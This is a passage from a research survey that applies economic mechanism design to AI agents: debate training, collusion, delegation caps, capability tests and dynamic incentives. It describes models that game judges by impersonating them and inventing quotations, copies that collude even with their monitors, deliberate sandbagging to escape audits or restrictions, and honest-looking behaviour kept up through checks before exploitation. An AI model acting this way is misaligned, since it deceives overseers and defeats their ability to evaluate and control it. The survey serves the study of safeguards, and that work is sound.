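| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

Coupling the agents' rewards removes most of the difference between the agents but leaves their average bias. Bergemann and colleagues say it is an open problem how best to couple rewards when no such function links the biases.

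The agents must also choose separately. If their biases are 0.1 and −0.2 and the company uses the correct unequal penalties, the loss is 0.00045. But if the agents maximise their combined payoff, both spend about 0.05 too little and the loss is roughly 0.005, eleven times as much. Cooperating in this way lowers the first agent's own payoff, so the second would have to compensate it.

### Debate as trained opposition

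The schemes described so far rely on finding agents with suitable biases. Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, instead creates the opposition through training. Two AI systems argue in front of a judge, and each earns a reward only for winning. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than making one convincing.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on hard mathematics problems. The same model acted as a solver, which wrote a solution, and as a critic, which argued within a word limit that the solution was wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each exchange eight times and did not change during training. The solver and the critic each received a reward equal to their share of the judge's votes. Kenton and colleagues knew the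 correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

When the solver was trained on the judge's votes alone, without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, which closed 45% of the gap to a model trained on the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak, so the method didn't depend on stopping training at the right moment. A developer who lacks correct answers can't identify that moment, because they can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

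The critic learned to attack correct solutions even when its prompt told it to confirm them, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected a solution. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote at length and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge in this way unless something restrains them. Their limits of up to 150 words worked, but also kept the critic from explaining subtle errors. They report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues also found that accuracy rose but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

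When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it voted, the critic often invented quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply then raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge, for which a reply made no difference. This loosely agrees with Krishna and Morgan's result on rebuttal, although their decision-maker is perfectly rational and so can't be swayed by the bold type and capital letters that the debaters learned to use.

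Debate suits mathematics because a judge can check at least some of the steps, so the debate is not pure cheap talk. It may work less well on questions of value or judgement, where the judge has less to check.

### Collusion and bad equilibria

In the earlier example, two agents each have a bias of 0.1, and the company spends the lower of their reports. If both report θ + 0.1, the company spends what each of them wants, so neither gains by changing its report. As long as the company sticks to its rule, this is also an equilibrium, and the company loses 0.01. There is an equilibrium for every shared exaggeration between 0 and 0.1, and both agents prefer the one at 0.1.

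A mechanism partially implements an outcome if at least one equilibrium produces it, and fully implements it if every equilibrium does. Peer scoring and the rule of spending the lower report only partially implement the outcomes they aim for. Adding more advisers doesn't necessarily help. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) proves that a truthful equilibrium exists with three or more senders, because one dissenting report makes no difference when all the others agree. For the same reason, one honest sender can't break up a false consensus. The proof doesn't establish which equilibrium the senders will reach or what happens if they coordinate. Procedures that let agents challenge one another in sequence, discussed under dynamic mechanisms, can remove some of the bad equilibria.

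Coupled rewards and competition among providers do better, because their guarantees cover every Nash equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains that one agent can make alone. In the machine example, suppose A's bonus for a purchase is 5 instead of 2. The condition that Collina and colleagues need still holds, with more weight on B. But each time the company buys a machine it doesn't need, A gains 4 and B loses 3. If A can compensate B, for instance by backing it in another decision, both benefit when B keeps quiet and A misleads the company. The company is then wrong in 30% of cases again. With the original bonuses, A would gain only 1 from each mistake, which is too little to compensate B.

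Most of these schemes work poorly with copies of one model. The copies have the same bias, so coupling their rewards achieves nothing, and adding more copies doesn't bring a weighted average of their payoffs closer to the user's. A critic is also likely to miss errors that come from a blind spot it shares with the solver. Copies may not even need to communicate to collude, because each can predict the other's report by working out what it would report itself. This makes it easy for both to settle on θ + 0.1.

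The debaters in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues were copies too, but training gave them opposed rewards. Apart from penalties for length and format, the two rewards added up to 1, so the copies couldn't both gain by colluding. This protects the designer only if the copies' goal is to maximize those rewards. If the model had acquired some other goal in earlier training, both copies would share it, and the critic might let a bad solution pass. Kenton and colleagues tried a version in which prompts told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead a weakened judge. Training overrode the solver's instructions, and its accuracy recovered to about the usual peak. They call this a relatively mild test, since a goal from a prompt may be much easier to override than one from training.

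None of these experiments shows whether AI systems collude when they would benefit from it. But Lorè and colleagues found that small models played more steadily when they could exchange messages, which suggests that quite simple systems can coordinate. UK AISI suggests that AI systems may be better able to collude than people, because they could show one another their code or reasoning to make a promise credible. They may also coordinate without communicating, in ways that people wouldn't expect and would find hard to detect. UK AISI lists as open problems how to stop an agent colluding with the system that monitors it, and how to define independence between two models. Models from different developers may not be independent if they learned from much the same data.

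## Setting an AI's permissions from its test results

Scoring rules and coupled rewards work only if the company can attach a reward to each report or action. A company that buys a finished AI system from a developer usually can't do that, but it can commit to a rule about which actions to permit. Economists call this delegation. The company announces the set of permitted actions, called the delegation set. The agent then learns θ and takes whichever permitted action it prefers.

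### Capping the agent's spending

Suppose the company lets the purchasing agent spend any amount up to a cap, ā. The agent spends θ + b if the cap allows it and ā if not. A lower cap prevents more overspending, but it also leaves the company short in the months when it needs the most. The company loses b² when θ is below ā − b and (ā − θ)² when θ is above it. For a cap between b and 1, the expected loss is therefore

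āb² + (1 − ā)³/3 − (2/3)b³.

This is smallest when (1 − ā)² = b², so the best cap is 1 − b and the loss is b² − (4/3)b³. With a bias of 0.1, the cap is 0.9, and the agent reaches it whenever θ is above 0.8. The average θ in those months is 0.9, so the cap equals what the company would spend if it knew only that θ was above 0.8.

*Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) credits Bengt Holmström, who posed the delegation problem in 1977, with proving that no other delegation set does better in this setting. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) cites a 1991 result by Melumad and Shibano that no other mechanism without payments does better either. The company therefore gains nothing by also asking the agent to explain its spending, unless it can check the explanation.

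| Bias | Loss with the best cheap talk | Loss if the agent chooses freely | Best cap | Loss with the best cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.95 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.9 | 0.0087 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.8 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.7 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.6 | 0.075 |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.5 | 0.083 |

At a bias of 0.1, almost all the gain comes from handing the decision to the agent, and the cap adds little. At 0.3, the agent is worth using only with a cap, which reduces the loss to 0.054. A capped agent remains useful until its bias reaches 0.5, twice the level at which its advice becomes worthless. A charge of 2b per unit would bring the loss to zero, so the last column also shows how much is lost by relying on permissions alone.

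A cap can't do worse than advice because, as Anesi and Seidmann point out, delegation is equivalent to cheap talk in which the receiver commits in advance to its response to every message. With a bias of 0.1, the company could match the best cheap talk by permitting only 0.15 and 0.65 and letting the agent choose between them, but the cap of 0.9 does better.

But the company has to keep its word. When the agent spends 0.6, the company can work out that θ is 0.5 and will want to cut the order. If it did, the agent would start to inflate its orders, and the two sides would be back to cheap talk. A company that deals with many agents over time may keep its word to protect its later dealings. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) studies a long-lived principal that faces a series of short-lived agents, and finds that a cap is still the best arrangement when biases are small.

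### Where a simple cap falls short

Sometimes the company should forbid amounts in the middle of the range. The earlier example had an agent with a bias of 0.4 that learns whether the right level is 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely. A penalty on spending 0.8 solved that problem completely. If the company uses a cap instead, the best cap is 0.8. The agent then spends 0.6 when it should spend 0.2, and the company loses 0.08 on average.

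The company does much better if it permits only 0.3 and 0.9. When the right level is 0.2, the agent's favourite amount is 0.6, which is equally far from both, so it is willing to spend 0.3. When the right level is 0.8, it spends 0.9. The company loses only 0.01, even though neither permitted amount is ever the one it wants. Anesi and Seidmann prove that the best delegation set has gaps of this kind whenever θ takes a finite number of equally likely, evenly spaced values and the bias is small enough for delegation to be worthwhile. As the number of values grows, the set converges to Holmström's simple cap.

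A gap can also encourage an agent to do its research. Ball and Gao study an agent that learns θ only if it makes an effort. An ignorant agent with a bias of 0.1 would like to spend 0.6. If the company forbids everything between 0.5 and 0.7, the agent can do no better than 0.5, which is also what an ignorant company would choose. When the agent is ignorant, the gap hurts the agent and helps the company, but it gets in the way when the agent knows θ. With an unbiased agent, a gap around 0.5 would hurt both when the agent is ignorant. Ball and Gao show that the designer therefore prefers a slightly biased agent to an unbiased one when the effort required is within a certain range.

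Caps fail with an agent that wants the largest possible budget whatever θ is. Such an agent always spends up to the cap, so the company learns nothing and might as well fix the amount itself. *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) analyses such agents and argues for rules under which the principal either accepts the agent's proposal or falls back on a default. Vetoes are less attractive when the agent's wishes do depend on θ. Dessein's *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) finds that keeping a right of veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. Requiring human approval for each of an AI system's actions may still be worthwhile, because it can catch honest mistakes, which none of these models include.

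When the conflict is less extreme, a range without gaps is often best. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that it is optimal when the two sides' preferences are aligned enough. In Ball and Gao's setting, a range without gaps is optimal if high values of θ don't become rare too quickly, and a smaller bias makes this condition easier to meet.

### Letting a test result set the cap

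So far every agent has been able to spend any amount. Suppose instead that agents differ in the largest order they can handle, c, because bigger orders take skills such as arranging credit. A test measures c, and an agent can score below its true ability but not above it, which is the simplest form of the verification order. AI researchers call deliberate underperformance on such a test sandbagging. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) reports that frontier models can sandbag, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that methods for detecting sandbagging still generalise poorly.

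For example, a company might have either of two agents, which it considers equally likely. One can handle orders up to 1 and the other only up to 0.9. If the more capable agent has a bias of 0.1 and the weaker one 0.3, the company wants caps of 0.9 for the more capable agent and 0.7 for the weaker one. It can set both caps because the weaker agent would prefer the higher one but can't pass the test for it. The company's average loss is then 0.0313, the same as if it knew which agent it had.

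If the biases are swapped, so that the abler agent has the bias of 0.3, the company would like to give it a cap of 0.7 and the weaker agent a cap of 0.9. But the abler agent can fail the harder test on purpose and receive the cap of 0.9. The company then loses 0.0360 on average, more than the 0.0332 it would lose if it didn't test and gave both agents a cap of 0.776.

Bergemann and colleagues generalize this. A higher cap never hurts an agent, and an agent can obtain any score up to its true ability. If a lower score ever brings a higher cap, some abler agents will aim for the lower score. The cap must therefore never fall as measured ability rises. Any schedule that meets this condition is safe from sandbagging, because underperforming can't raise an agent's cap. By the revelation principle, the company can't avoid this condition by using the scores more cleverly.

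They assume that the bias is a known function of ability, b(c), and that every agent learns θ exactly. If the company knew an agent's ability, it would set the cap at 1 − b(c) or at c, the most the agent can spend, whichever is lower. Testing gives the company the same payoff as knowing the agent's ability if and only if this ideal cap never falls as ability rises, which is always true if abler agents are less biased.

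If abler agents are more biased, the best schedule is a single cap for everyone, and the test adds nothing. The company would like to tighten the cap as ability rises, sandbagging rules that out, and the closest it can get is to keep the cap level. The common cap a* satisfies

(1 − a*)² = average of b(c)² among agents with c above a*.

Only those agents matter because the cap doesn't restrict anyone else.

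In one of their examples, the bias is b(c) = 0.4c − 0.1. Suppose ability is equally likely to be anything from 0.5 to 1, so that the bias runs from 0.1 to 0.3. The company's ideal cap rises with ability up to about 0.79 and then falls to 0.7. The common cap is about 0.75, which can be checked by substitution. Agents with abilities above 0.75 have biases between 0.2 and 0.3, whose average square is about 0.063. The square root of that is about 0.25, and 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

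| Policy | Company's loss |
|---|---|
| No cap | 0.0396 |
| Ideal caps, which abler agents evade by sandbagging | 0.0372 |
| Common cap of about 0.75 | 0.0371 |
| Ideal caps, if the company knew every agent's ability | 0.0370 |

Sandbagging leaves the company only slightly worse off here, because most of the benefit comes from having a cap at all and the ideal caps for the abler agents are all fairly close to 0.75. The difference was larger with the two agents, whose ideal caps were 0.7 and 0.9. It could be larger still in applications where harm grows faster than the square of the error, which this model doesn't cover.

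The bias could also rise with ability and then fall, if systems of middling ability are the least aligned. Bergemann and colleagues give an example in which it rises from 0.08 to 0.48 at an ability of 0.75, then falls back to 0.08 at an ability of 1. To find the best caps, the designer fits a non-increasing curve to the squared biases, as closely as the agents' abilities permit, and subtracts the curve's square root from 1. If all abilities from 0.5 to 1 are equally likely, agents with abilities between about 0.57 and 0.84 share a cap of about 0.57. For abilities above about 0.84, the cap rises, reaching 0.92 for the most able agents, which can prove that they belong to the well-aligned group.

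These schedules are the best among caps. Delegation sets with gaps can sometimes do slightly better, though Bergemann and colleagues report that caps come close in simulations. A cap also has to cover actions that the company never thought of, a problem discussed in "When the AI may have unknown actions: robust contracts".

The assumption that the company knows how bias changes with ability is harder to defend. More capable systems might converge on human values, as Bergemann and colleagues mention, or they might be more misaligned, and their model does not assume either. Suppose the company sets a cap of 0.9 for the abler of the two agents and 0.7 for the weaker one, but the abler agent is the more biased. The company's loss is then 0.0393, compared with 0.0313 if it had guessed right and 0.0332 with a common cap. It would have to be over three-quarters sure of its guess for those two caps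 to be a better choice than a common one.

### Company policies that tighten as ability rises

AI companies already link deployment to test results. Bergemann and colleagues cite Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2024, which called for stricter demonstrations of safety as a model's potential for catastrophic harm increased. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of 2025 required a governance body to approve the safety case before the general release of a model that had reached a critical capability level. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of 2025 ruled out deploying a model at its "High" capability threshold until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks. All three are mechanisms in the economic sense because they publicly commit the company to conditions of use that depend on capability results.

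They also tighten the conditions as ability rises. If a higher score therefore brings less freedom to act, a strategic system has a reason to score lower. This incentive is the same whatever the reason for the tightening, even if a company restricts more able systems because criminals could misuse them and not because it thinks they are more biased.

A safeguard avoids the problem if it doesn't hinder the AI system's objective, however burdensome it is for the company. Protecting a model from theft doesn't hinder a purchasing agent whose objective depends only on spending, so the company can reserve this protection for high scorers without giving the agent a reason to sandbag. The same is true of checks on who is using the system.

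Monitoring, by contrast, can give an agent a reason to fail the test. Suppose the company audits every agent that passes the harder test so thoroughly that the agent has to spend exactly θ. The company then loses nothing, so the audits make the agent more useful. But an agent with a bias of 0.3 loses 0.09 under the audits and only about 0.021 if it fails the test and receives a cap of 0.9. It will therefore fail the test and avoid the audits. A company that can afford such audits should impose them whatever the score.

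The company could also give a flat bonus for admitting an ability, as the general framework allows. An agent with a bias of 0.3 loses 0.072 under a cap of 0.7, about 0.051 more than under a cap of 0.9. If passing the harder test brings a bonus worth slightly more than 0.051 to the agent, the abler agent will pass and accept the tighter cap. The company's loss then falls from 0.0332 to 0.0313, not counting the bonus. If the company can offer only permissions, the bonus would have to be extra freedom on another task, where the agent's bias may also do harm.

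A policy can therefore place some stricter safeguards on more capable systems, as long as they value the whole package for a high score at least as much as the package for a lower one. To design such a policy, the company needs to know roughly what the system values. The argument also assumes that the system behaves as if it connects its score with its later permissions. "When the designer cannot bind itself or the AI cannot tell a test from real use" discusses the different case of a system that can't tell whether it is being tested.

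### One cap for an unknown bias

Suppose all agents can spend any amount, so a test of ability can't tell them apart, and the company knows only how likely each bias is. It should then average the condition for the best cap over the possible biases, which gives (1 − ā)² = E[b²], or

ā = 1 − √E[b²].

If the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, the mean squared bias is 0.05 and the cap is 0.776. With this cap, the company loses 0.033, compared with 0.050 if the agent chooses freely. The cap would be 0.8 if the agent were known to have the average bias of 0.2. It is tighter here because large biases do disproportionate harm.

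Asking the agent about its bias doesn't help. Bergemann and colleagues prove that letting the agent choose from a menu of delegation sets does no better than the single cap, as long as the cap is at least as high as every possible bias. A more biased agent gains more from a higher cap, but the company wants to give it a lower one. An agent with a bias of 0.3 would therefore claim whatever bias got it the higher cap.

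The agent might also want to spend too little. Laussel and Long (2019) study voters who write a constitution before they know what policies a future politician will favour, and find that the constitution should set both a cap and a floor. Setting both works very well in the purchasing problem if the company knows the size of the bias but not its direction. Suppose the agent wants to spend either 0.3 too much or 0.3 too little, and the company permits anything from 0.3 to 0.7. The floor never constrains an agent that wants to overspend, and the cap never constrains one that wants to underspend, so the company loses 0.054, the same as if it had known the direction.

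### What better alignment and better understanding are worth together

The mean squared bias equals the square of the average bias plus the variance. In the example with biases of 0.1 and 0.3, it is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. Bergemann and colleagues use the average bias to measure alignment and the variance to measure interpretability, meaning how well the designer understands what training has produced. Lower variance means better understanding. The squared average bias and the variance are perfect substitutes in setting the cap, so the company should be as strict with this agent as with one whose bias is known to be about 0.224, the square root of 0.05.

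They affect the loss differently. The table shows the company's loss under the best cap for two average biases. For each average, the bias is either known exactly or equally likely to be 0.1 above or below the average.

| Average bias | Bias certain | Bias 0.1 above or below the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.0293 | 0.0332 |
| 0.1 | 0.0087 | 0.0154 |

Removing uncertainty about the bias reduces the expected loss by about 0.004 when the average bias is 0.2 and by about 0.007 when it is 0.1. Halving the average bias from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the loss by about 0.018 when the bias is uncertain and by about 0.021 when it is certain. Better alignment and better understanding therefore raise each other's value. Bergemann and colleagues prove this for any symmetric distribution of biases, as long as every bias is between zero and the cap.

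The cap links the value of alignment to the value of understanding the agent. If the agent chose freely, removing the uncertainty would save 0.01 at either average bias. A badly aligned agent gets a tight cap, which already limits much of the damage that an unexpectedly high bias could do. A better-aligned agent gets more freedom, so more depends on whether the company is right about it. Better understanding makes that freedom safer to give, which makes alignment more valuable.

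When the average bias is high enough, more uncertainty about the bias reduces the company's loss. If the bias is known to be 0.35, the company loses 0.0653. If it is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.45, the company loses 0.0648. The loss is smaller because the company gains a lot if the bias turns out to be low, while the cap limits what it loses if the bias is high.

The cap also changes which training method a developer should choose. Bergemann and colleagues consider a range of methods in which each reduction in the average bias makes the result less predictable. A developer that plans to let the agent choose freely picks a method with an average bias of about 0.31 and a standard deviation of about 0.11. One that plans to use the best cap can accept more uncertainty, because the cap limits the worst outcomes, so it picks an average of about 0.28 and a standard deviation of about 0.20.

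All these comparisons hold the average bias fixed and change the spread around it, so they describe a training method with more predictable results. Examining a finished model shows whether its bias is 0.1 or 0.3, whereas more predictable training would replace both with 0.2. If the company learned the bias before setting the cap, its average loss would fall by 0.0019, from 0.0332 to 0.0313. With biases of 0 and 0.2, the loss would fall by only 0.0008, because the cap would be looser and bind in fewer months, so a slight error in it would add less to the loss. In this example, inspecting finished models helps more when alignment is poor, the opposite of the result for predictable training.

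## Incentives over a continuing relationship: dynamic mechanisms

A company that uses the same agent repeatedly can make next month's permissions depend on this month's conduct. If the company can commit to such a rule, it can influence the agent without paying it or measuring every action.

Suppose an agent can gain 1 now by misbehaving. The company catches misconduct with probability 0.2 and then withdraws the agent's access for good. The agent discounts the future at 0.9, which means that something worth 1 next month is worth 0.9 to it now. If L is what the agent's access from next month onwards is worth to it, misconduct doesn't pay when

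0.2 × 0.9 × L ≥ 1, or L ≥ 5.6.

An agent that expects to keep its access indefinitely reaches this total if access is worth about 0.56 a month, because 0.56/(1 − 0.9) = 5.6.

The purchasing agent is fairly easy to discipline in this way. Suppose the company tells it to spend exactly θ and audits a random selection of months. If an audit finds overspending, the company takes the decision back for good and spends 1/2 every month. An agent with bias b gains b² in a month when it overspends. Losing the decision lowers its payoff by 1/12 in every later month, or 0.83 in total after discounting. It therefore obeys if the chance of an audit is at least b²/(0.9 × 0.83), which is 1.3% for a bias of 0.1 and 12% for a bias of 0.3. The company then loses only the cost of the audits, whereas under the best cap it loses 0.054 when the bias is 0.3.

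The inequality has to hold every month for that month's most tempting opportunity. If misconduct in one month would gain the system 100, future access must be worth 556 to deter it, even if the system has a long record of good conduct on small tasks. The threat of losing access also doesn't deter misconduct that would put the system beyond the company's control, because the company could then no longer withdraw access.

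### When the agent knows the last month

Suppose the agent knows that the company will retire it after month 12. In month 12 it has no future access to lose, so it misbehaves. If the misconduct would harm the company more than the agent's work benefits it, the company will withdraw access after month 11. The agent then has no future access to lose in month 11 either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to month 1.

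A company that can commit limits the damage by promising not to revoke access before the end unless it catches the agent misbehaving. The agent then has future access to lose in every month but the last. If access is worth 5 a month to the agent, apart from any gain from misconduct, the agent misbehaves only in the last month. If access is worth 0.6 a month, just above what an indefinite relationship requires, it misbehaves in each of the last 11 months.

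The company can also keep the end date uncertain. If the relationship has a 10% chance of ending each month, the agent discounts the future at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the access it stands to lose must be worth 6.2 instead of 5.6. Alternatively, the company can promise a reward for a clean record, worth 5.6 to the agent and given a month after it retires. This works only if the agent values something the company can still give it by then. This is a practical problem because developers often replace AI models.

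### Short-sighted agents

Training a system to care little about the future, as UK AISI's agenda suggests, would give it less reason to carry out a long plan. In the cheap talk example, an agent with a bias of 0.1 reported honestly through m months of checks to avoid retraining, so that it could exaggerate afterwards. That agent gave the future full weight. If its discount factor is δ, it prefers this plan to exaggerating at once only when

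δᵐ > 1 − δ.

With a discount factor of 0.9, the agent keeps up the pretence through as many as 21 months of checks, but with a factor of 0.5, two months are enough to expose it.

But the same change weakens the threat of losing access. At a discount factor of 0.5, access must be worth 5 a month, instead of 0.56, to deter misconduct that gains the agent 1. Audits also become less effective. An agent with a bias of 0.1 now obeys only if the chance of an audit is at least 12%, and one with a bias of 0.3 overspends even if the company audits every month. If the discount factor is zero, threats about the future have no effect.

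*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* quantifies the trade-off with two models. In the first, an agent takes a test, and the company publishes its score with probability ω. Each point of a published score lowers the agent's chance of deployment by ν, and deployment is worth B to the agent. Underperforming by x points reduces the agent's payoff by x²/2, so it underperforms by δBων. In the second, two agents compete for one future deployment. Effort e reduces an agent's payoff by e²/2, and each unit by which it outdoes its rival raises its chance of deployment by μ, so each agent exerts effort δBμ.

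If B is 1 and both ων and μ are 0.2, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 sandbags by 0.18 in the first model and exerts effort of 0.18 in the second. With a discount factor of 0.1, both figures fall to 0.02, so making the agent more short-sighted reduces unwanted sandbagging and desired effort in the same proportion.

A designer who can see where the unwanted incentive comes from does better to change the rule than to rely on the agent being short-sighted. If higher scores never reduce the agent's freedom, ν is zero and the sandbagging stops, while the competition for future deployment still works. Short-sightedness is more useful against plans that the designer can't foresee. A short-sighted agent still responds to a scoring rule or a cap that applies this month, so the designer can use those instead of long-term promises. The competition can fail, however, if the two agents agree to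 make no effort, since each would still have an even chance of deployment without doing the work.

### Charging agents for their effect on others

Vickrey's auction rewards honest bidding for a single licence. Over several periods, an agent's value can depend on what it received earlier, and holding a separate auction in each period then no longer rewards honest bidding.

Suppose two AI agents need the same computer for two months, and only one can use it each month. Agent A's work is worth 5 in either month. Agent B's work is worth 3 in the first month. If B gets the computer that month, it learns enough to make its work worth 9 in the second. Otherwise, its work is worth 3 again. Giving B both months produces 12, and giving them to A produces 10. In an auction for the first month alone, an honest B bids 3 and loses to A, so B would have to exaggerate the value of its first-month work to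 win.

*The Dynamic Pivot Mechanism* (Bergemann and Välimäki, 2010) solves this by having the agents report what they know each month while the designer plans ahead. Each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Here B gets the computer in both months and pays 5 each time, because that is what A would have produced. B loses 2 in the first month and gains 4 in the second, for a net gain of 2, which is what its presence adds to the total. A receives nothing and pays nothing. In every month, honesty is each agent's best response if the others also report honestly, whatever they know, and no agent would do better by leaving.

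*The uniqueness of dynamic Groves mechanisms on restricted domains* (2020) gives a general form that makes the reason easier to see. Each agent's expected total payoff is the value that all agents produce together, minus an amount that its own reports can't affect. The agent therefore wants to maximize that joint value, and honest reports help the designer do so. In the pivot mechanism, the amount subtracted is the value the others could produce without the agent, which is 10 in B's case.

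The team mechanism of Athey and Segal (2013), in *An Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, subtracts nothing. In the example, A and B would each end up with 12, so the designer would have to add 12 to what the computer produces. Athey and Segal then show how to balance the budget so that payments among the agents sum to zero. Each agent receives the amount by which its latest report changes the others' expected future payoffs, and the others pay for it. An agent might learn from earlier reports what charges are coming and lie to avoid them. These payments remove that incentive because an honest agent's reports change the others' expected future payoffs by zero on average, so nobody can gain by manipulating what it expects to pay. Csóka (2021), in *A Robust Efficient Dynamic Mechanism*, notes that Athey and Segal's result uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is best given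 its beliefs about what the others know and will do.

The pivot mechanism doesn't balance its budget. *Dynamic mechanism design* (2021) works through the case of a buyer and a seller. If the buyer values a good at 5 and the seller values it at 2, the buyer pays 2 and the seller receives 5. This leaves a deficit of 3, which the designer might recover through participation fees. A deficit is harmless if the payments are rewards in a training run, but it matters if they are computing time or real money.

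A more serious limitation for AI safety is that these mechanisms maximise the total payoff, including the payoffs of misaligned agents. If the company counts as a participant in the purchasing problem, the total loss is (a − θ)² + (a − θ − b)², which is smallest when spending is θ + b/2. The efficient mechanism therefore sets spending halfway between the company's preferred level, θ, and the agent's, θ + b. The company loses b²/4, or 0.0025 for a bias of 0.1, the same as under the scoring rule with k = 1. To do better, the company has to give its own payoff more weight than the agent's.

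Both mechanisms are also simplest when each participant knows its own payoff. In the purchasing problem, the company's payoff depends on θ, which only the agent knows. *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations* (2015) cites a result by Jehiel and Moldovanu that a mechanism with a single round of reports can't be both truthful and efficient in such settings. Claudio Mezzetti's solution adds a second round, in which participants report how the outcome turned out for them. The company can make this second report only if it learns θ, for example at the end of the month.

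### Why early restrictions fade

A company that cares about its own share also has to consider information rent, which is what the designer gives up because the agent knows something the designer doesn't.

Suppose the company decides how much control q, such as access to tools, to give an agent. Each unit is worth η to the agent, and η is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Providing control costs the company q²/2, and the agent pays for what it gets. If the company knew η, it would provide q = η and charge the agent the full value of that control. If η is private, an agent with a high value can claim a lower one to pay less. The company discourages this by giving less control to agents that report low values. Giving more control to an agent with value η increases the surplus the company must leave to every agent with a higher value, and a share 1 − η of agents have higher values.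 The best level of control for the company is therefore η − (1 − η), or zero if this is negative. An agent with a value of 0.5 gets no control, a distortion of 0.5 from what it would get if the company knew η.

Now suppose the relationship continues and the agent's value changes each month according to

ηₜ₊₁ = 0.8ηₜ + a random shock.

The impulse response measures how much a small change in the first month's type still affects the type in month t. Here it is 0.8ᵗ⁻¹. Novikov credits Alessandro Pavan, Ilya Segal and Juuso Toikka with the formula that makes this useful. The agent's expected payoff V rises with its initial type at the rate

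dV/dη₁ = E[Σ δᵗ⁻¹ Iₜ ∂uₜ/∂ηₜ],

where Iₜ is the impulse response and ∂uₜ/∂ηₜ is how much a higher type would benefit the agent in month t. The distortion is proportional to Iₜ. For an agent whose first value was 0.5, it is 0.5 in the first month, then 0.40, 0.32, 0.26 and 0.20, and after five months it is 0.16.

The distortion fades because the agent's only advantage is what it knew at the start. Neither side can foresee the later shocks, so the company can charge in advance for their expected value. As the first month's type becomes less predictive of the current type, restricting control does less to reduce the rent.

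This is less encouraging for a company whose AI model has fixed weights, because the model's preferences and abilities may persist almost completely. At a persistence of 0.99, a distortion of 0.5 is still 0.48 after five months, and at a persistence of 1 it stays at 0.5.

### A dynamic framework for AI agents

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, by the economist Guoqiang Tian, combines this theory with the framework of Bergemann and colleagues. The October 2026 version is an unreviewed preprint. It is purely theoretical, so it contains no evidence about how AI systems behave.

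An agent's type has the same four parts as in the static model, but it can change from month to month, partly in response to the agent's own actions. The sequence of report, recommendation, signal and action repeats every month. The company may see only the public outcome, such as a delivery, and not the action that led to it. Whatever becomes public can affect the next month's terms.

By Tian's revelation principle, the designer can still restrict attention to mechanisms in which the agent reports honestly and follows the recommendation. The proof extends the static argument by keeping an imaginary record of play in the old mechanism. Each time the agent reports a type, the new mechanism computes the message that type would have sent after the recorded history, adds the message to the record, and applies the old rule. As in the static case, any lie in the new mechanism corresponds to a message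 the agent could have sent in the old one.

The designer doesn't have to check each of the enormous number of possible long-term plans. Tian proves that it is enough to check that, after every possible history, the agent can't gain by lying or disobeying in a single month and behaving well afterwards. The check must allow an agent that has lied to choose its best action afterwards. In the opening example, deterring an agent from misbehaving every month takes exactly the same threat as deterring it from misbehaving once. The result holds for any finite number of months, and for an endless relationship if payoffs in the distant future matter little enough. But the designer must know how every type would value every later month, which is a lot to know about an AI system.

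The framework separates three costs of controlling an agent:

- The information rent comes from what the agent knew at the start, and shrinks with the impulse response.
- The verification rent can arise when an agent can hide an ability but can't fake one. The designer then has to deter only understatement, so it may let the agent's payoff rise faster with its reported type than an ordinary mechanism would allow. The extra payoff is the verification rent.
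- Hidden action limits what the company can ask for, because it has to motivate an action that it can't see. This cost takes the form of plans that the company has to give up, and no separate payment corresponds to it.

Tests only take away lies that the agent could otherwise tell, so any mechanism that works without tests still works with them. Tests are therefore not harmful, though the name "verification rent" makes them sound so. The company pays this rent only when that lets it use a better plan, as with the flat bonus for admitting an ability.

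### Staged autonomy

Tian applies the framework to an agent that receives more control over time. As before, the company chooses q, but the agent now also chooses how intensively to use its control, measured by a number a from 0 to 1. The agent has a preferred intensity ā, and departing from it lowers the agent's payoff by γ(a − ā)²/2. The company earns βqa from the agent's work and pays q²/2 to provide control. It can't reward the agent directly for its choice of a. It can create incentives through visible results, but only up to a maximum strength.

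The table applies Tian's formulas with β = 0.5, γ = 1, ā = 0.4 and a maximum incentive of 0.25. The agent's value of control starts at 0.5, persists at a rate of 0.8, and happens to stay at 0.5. With full knowledge and full control over the agent's actions, the company would set q at 0.93 every month.

| Month | Reduction due to the information rent | Reduction due to hidden action | Control granted |
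|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.57 |
| 6 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.66 |
| Long run | 0 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

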